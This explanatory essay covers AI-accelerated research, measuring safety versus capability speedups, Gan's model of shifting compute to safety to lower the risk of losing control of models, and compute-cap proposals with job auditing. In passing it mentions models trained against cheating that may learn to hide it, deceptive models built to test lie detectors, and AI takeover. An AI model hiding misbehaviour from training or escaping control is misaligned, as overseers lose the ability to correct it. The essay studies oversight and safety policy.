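In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if a 100-day project is half people's work and half waiting for experiments to run, making the people 12 times as fast shortens it to about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding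 up researchers' work fivefold would double the pace of AI progress. As researchers get faster, waiting for chips takes up a larger share of each project, so it matters more which projects get them.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much

METR's estimate covers capabilities, so safety research at Anthropic may have sped up more, less or not at all. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A developer can see whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but a safety researcher who trains a model to stop cheating may only have taught it to hide the cheating. A thousand agents doing the same research could all make the same mistake.

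Automation could also favour protection in some areas. Forecasts of who might attempt a biological attack may improve before the research that would help the attackers, if the forecasts are easier to automate. Agents leave long records of what they do, which makes their work easier to inspect than a person's, and they free researchers to check results. However, the lab may prefer to use that time for capabilities. It may also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who understand its code well enough to notice a mistake.

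Chan and colleagues propose several measures that would help settle this, and three of them compare safety with capabilities directly. A lab can test AI systems on both kinds of research task. This is fairly easy, but systems that do well on the tests may not speed up real projects. The lab can also survey its staff, but they may overestimate the benefit, as Anthropic's polls probably show. The best measure is an experiment in which researchers do randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. This takes much more effort, because the lab has to set up comparable tasks and people have to judge the results without knowing which ones involved AI.

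Suppose such an experiment found that AI cut a typical capability task from ten hours to five, but a safety task only from ten hours to eight. Development would then be twice as fast and safety research 1.25 times as fast. If the output of safety research grows with the square root of its compute, safety research would need about 2.6 times as much compute to keep up with development. A lab that gives safety 6% of its research compute would have to give it about 15%.

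Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how they distribute compute and how many researchers they employ. These figures are easier to collect, and governments could gather them in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. But the figures measure what goes into safety research, and a lab could double its safety compute without learning anything new. A sensible approach would begin with these figures and the tests, then add a few small experiments on the kinds of safety work that seem hardest to automate.

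### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Gan models a lab that has to find more compute for safety without harming its customers too much. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At these shares, it takes 18 months to get from an AI system that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. During those months it might lose control of its models for good. The chance of this in any month depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much safety researchers have learned:

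monthly hazard = (danger of having the models + danger of advancing them) × e^(−S)

The hazard halves each time S, the stock of safety knowledge, rises by 0.69. At the starting shares S rises by 0.086 a month, so by month 18 the hazard is 79% lower than it would be if nobody had learned anything. Half of this learning comes from watching the models the lab already runs, which takes no extra compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

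Gan assumes that a regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. In his main scenario the chance of catastrophe at the starting shares is 75%. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, the results are:

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
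| 26% until models are 30% of the way to the endpoint, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, then less in steps until it is 5% at the halfway point | 51% |

Customers lose the same value of service under all three plans with extra safety compute, and capability research goes at full speed in each. The early plans do better because knowledge reduces the hazard in every month after the lab gains it, so knowledge gained in the last month helps little. Customers also lose less when the lab takes compute from them early, because it then has fewer chips and its models are less useful. In the growth models, by contrast, a society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer. Gan gets the opposite result partly because he assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months and that a lost service counts equally whenever customers lose it.

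Taking compute from capability research slows the lab. Each percentage point moved delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, and halving the research share delays it by about four months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the lab at each dangerous stage longer. On balance, in Gan's main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

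But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for capability research once it reaches the endpoint. If customers could use all those chips straight away, their share of computing power would jump to 95%, and taking the safety compute from them now would do less harm than the delay. If they could use none of those chips, a delay would hurt them little, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers' share after the endpoint is 63.5%.

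The cheaper source of compute for safety also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. Gan finds that when this share starts above about 64%, slowing capability research is cheaper regardless of how much compute customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Under Gan's model, this suggests that Anthropic should take safety compute from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

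Gan's percentages are a scenario's assumptions and results, and he doesn't present them as estimates. He took the starting 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40%, as the same group judged it would. Someone who thinks a pause would achieve less should also expect less from safety compute. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% and a pause would reduce it in the same proportion, the best early plan lowers it to 14%. The advice about who should give up compute stays the same, so it is a little more useful than the percentages.

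The starting shares are assumptions as well. Gan cites Anthropic's 6% as support for his 5%, but the company's figure is a share of research compute and his is a share of all compute. In his model, research gets 55% of all compute, so safety's 5% is about 9% of research compute. If a lab gave customers 45% of its compute and safety 6% of its research compute, safety would get 3.3% of the total. His model therefore starts with a somewhat larger share for safety than the Anthropic snapshot he cites.

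A 51% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, but in the model a lab can't get it much lower without larger sacrifices. If the regulator let customers lose 69% of their services and also allowed cuts to capability research, the best plan would lower the risk to between 15% and 21%, depending on how many of the freed chips customers could use. The model assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the division of compute. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the code under Gan's direction, and Gan says he checked the output.

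### Minimum shares and the purpose of a job

The AI Futures Project proposal that Gan draws on would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research whose results are open to others. It would also limit which models a lab may use for research and cap monthly risk. A minimum for safety alone doesn't slow capability research, because the lab can take the compute from customers. Setting both minimums does limit it, since if customers must get at least 45% and safety at least 15%, at most 40% is left for capability research.

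In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later proposal from the same group, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting capability research directly. In their illustration of a lab today, capability research uses about two-thirds of all compute and other research uses 4%. They estimate very roughly that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

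Either kind of rule requires someone to check what the chips are doing. Chips are easy to count, and a cloud company can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. The job's purpose is harder to see. Suppose a log records 10,000 hours of chip time spent training a model on examples of successful lies. A safety team might be building a deceptive model to test its lie detector, or another team might be making a sales agent more persuasive, and the chips would do much the same work in either case.

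Larsen and Dean want companies to log who started each job, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would publish these where false statements are penalized, such as in its financial reports. According to the proposal's website, the basic method couldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to other research in their illustration. The error would matter less for the cap, since a company that reported 15% would be using at most about 21%.

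Their rule counts any job that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar view, because they think it is worse to let capability research escape the limit than to count some harmless work against it. They ignore jobs that use very little compute. A strict rule is a good way to stop capability research from being relabelled as safety work, but it also discourages some useful safety research. Under such a rule, the early work on training models with human feedback would have competed for the same chips as the next large model. A regulator could reduce the harm by reserving part of the capability allowance for mixed projects that publish their results.

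A limit on compute will also become weaker as researchers learn to do more with each chip. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains. If a lab's methods become twice as efficient in a year, a cap of 15% of compute will allow as much capability research as a 30% cap would have allowed the year before.
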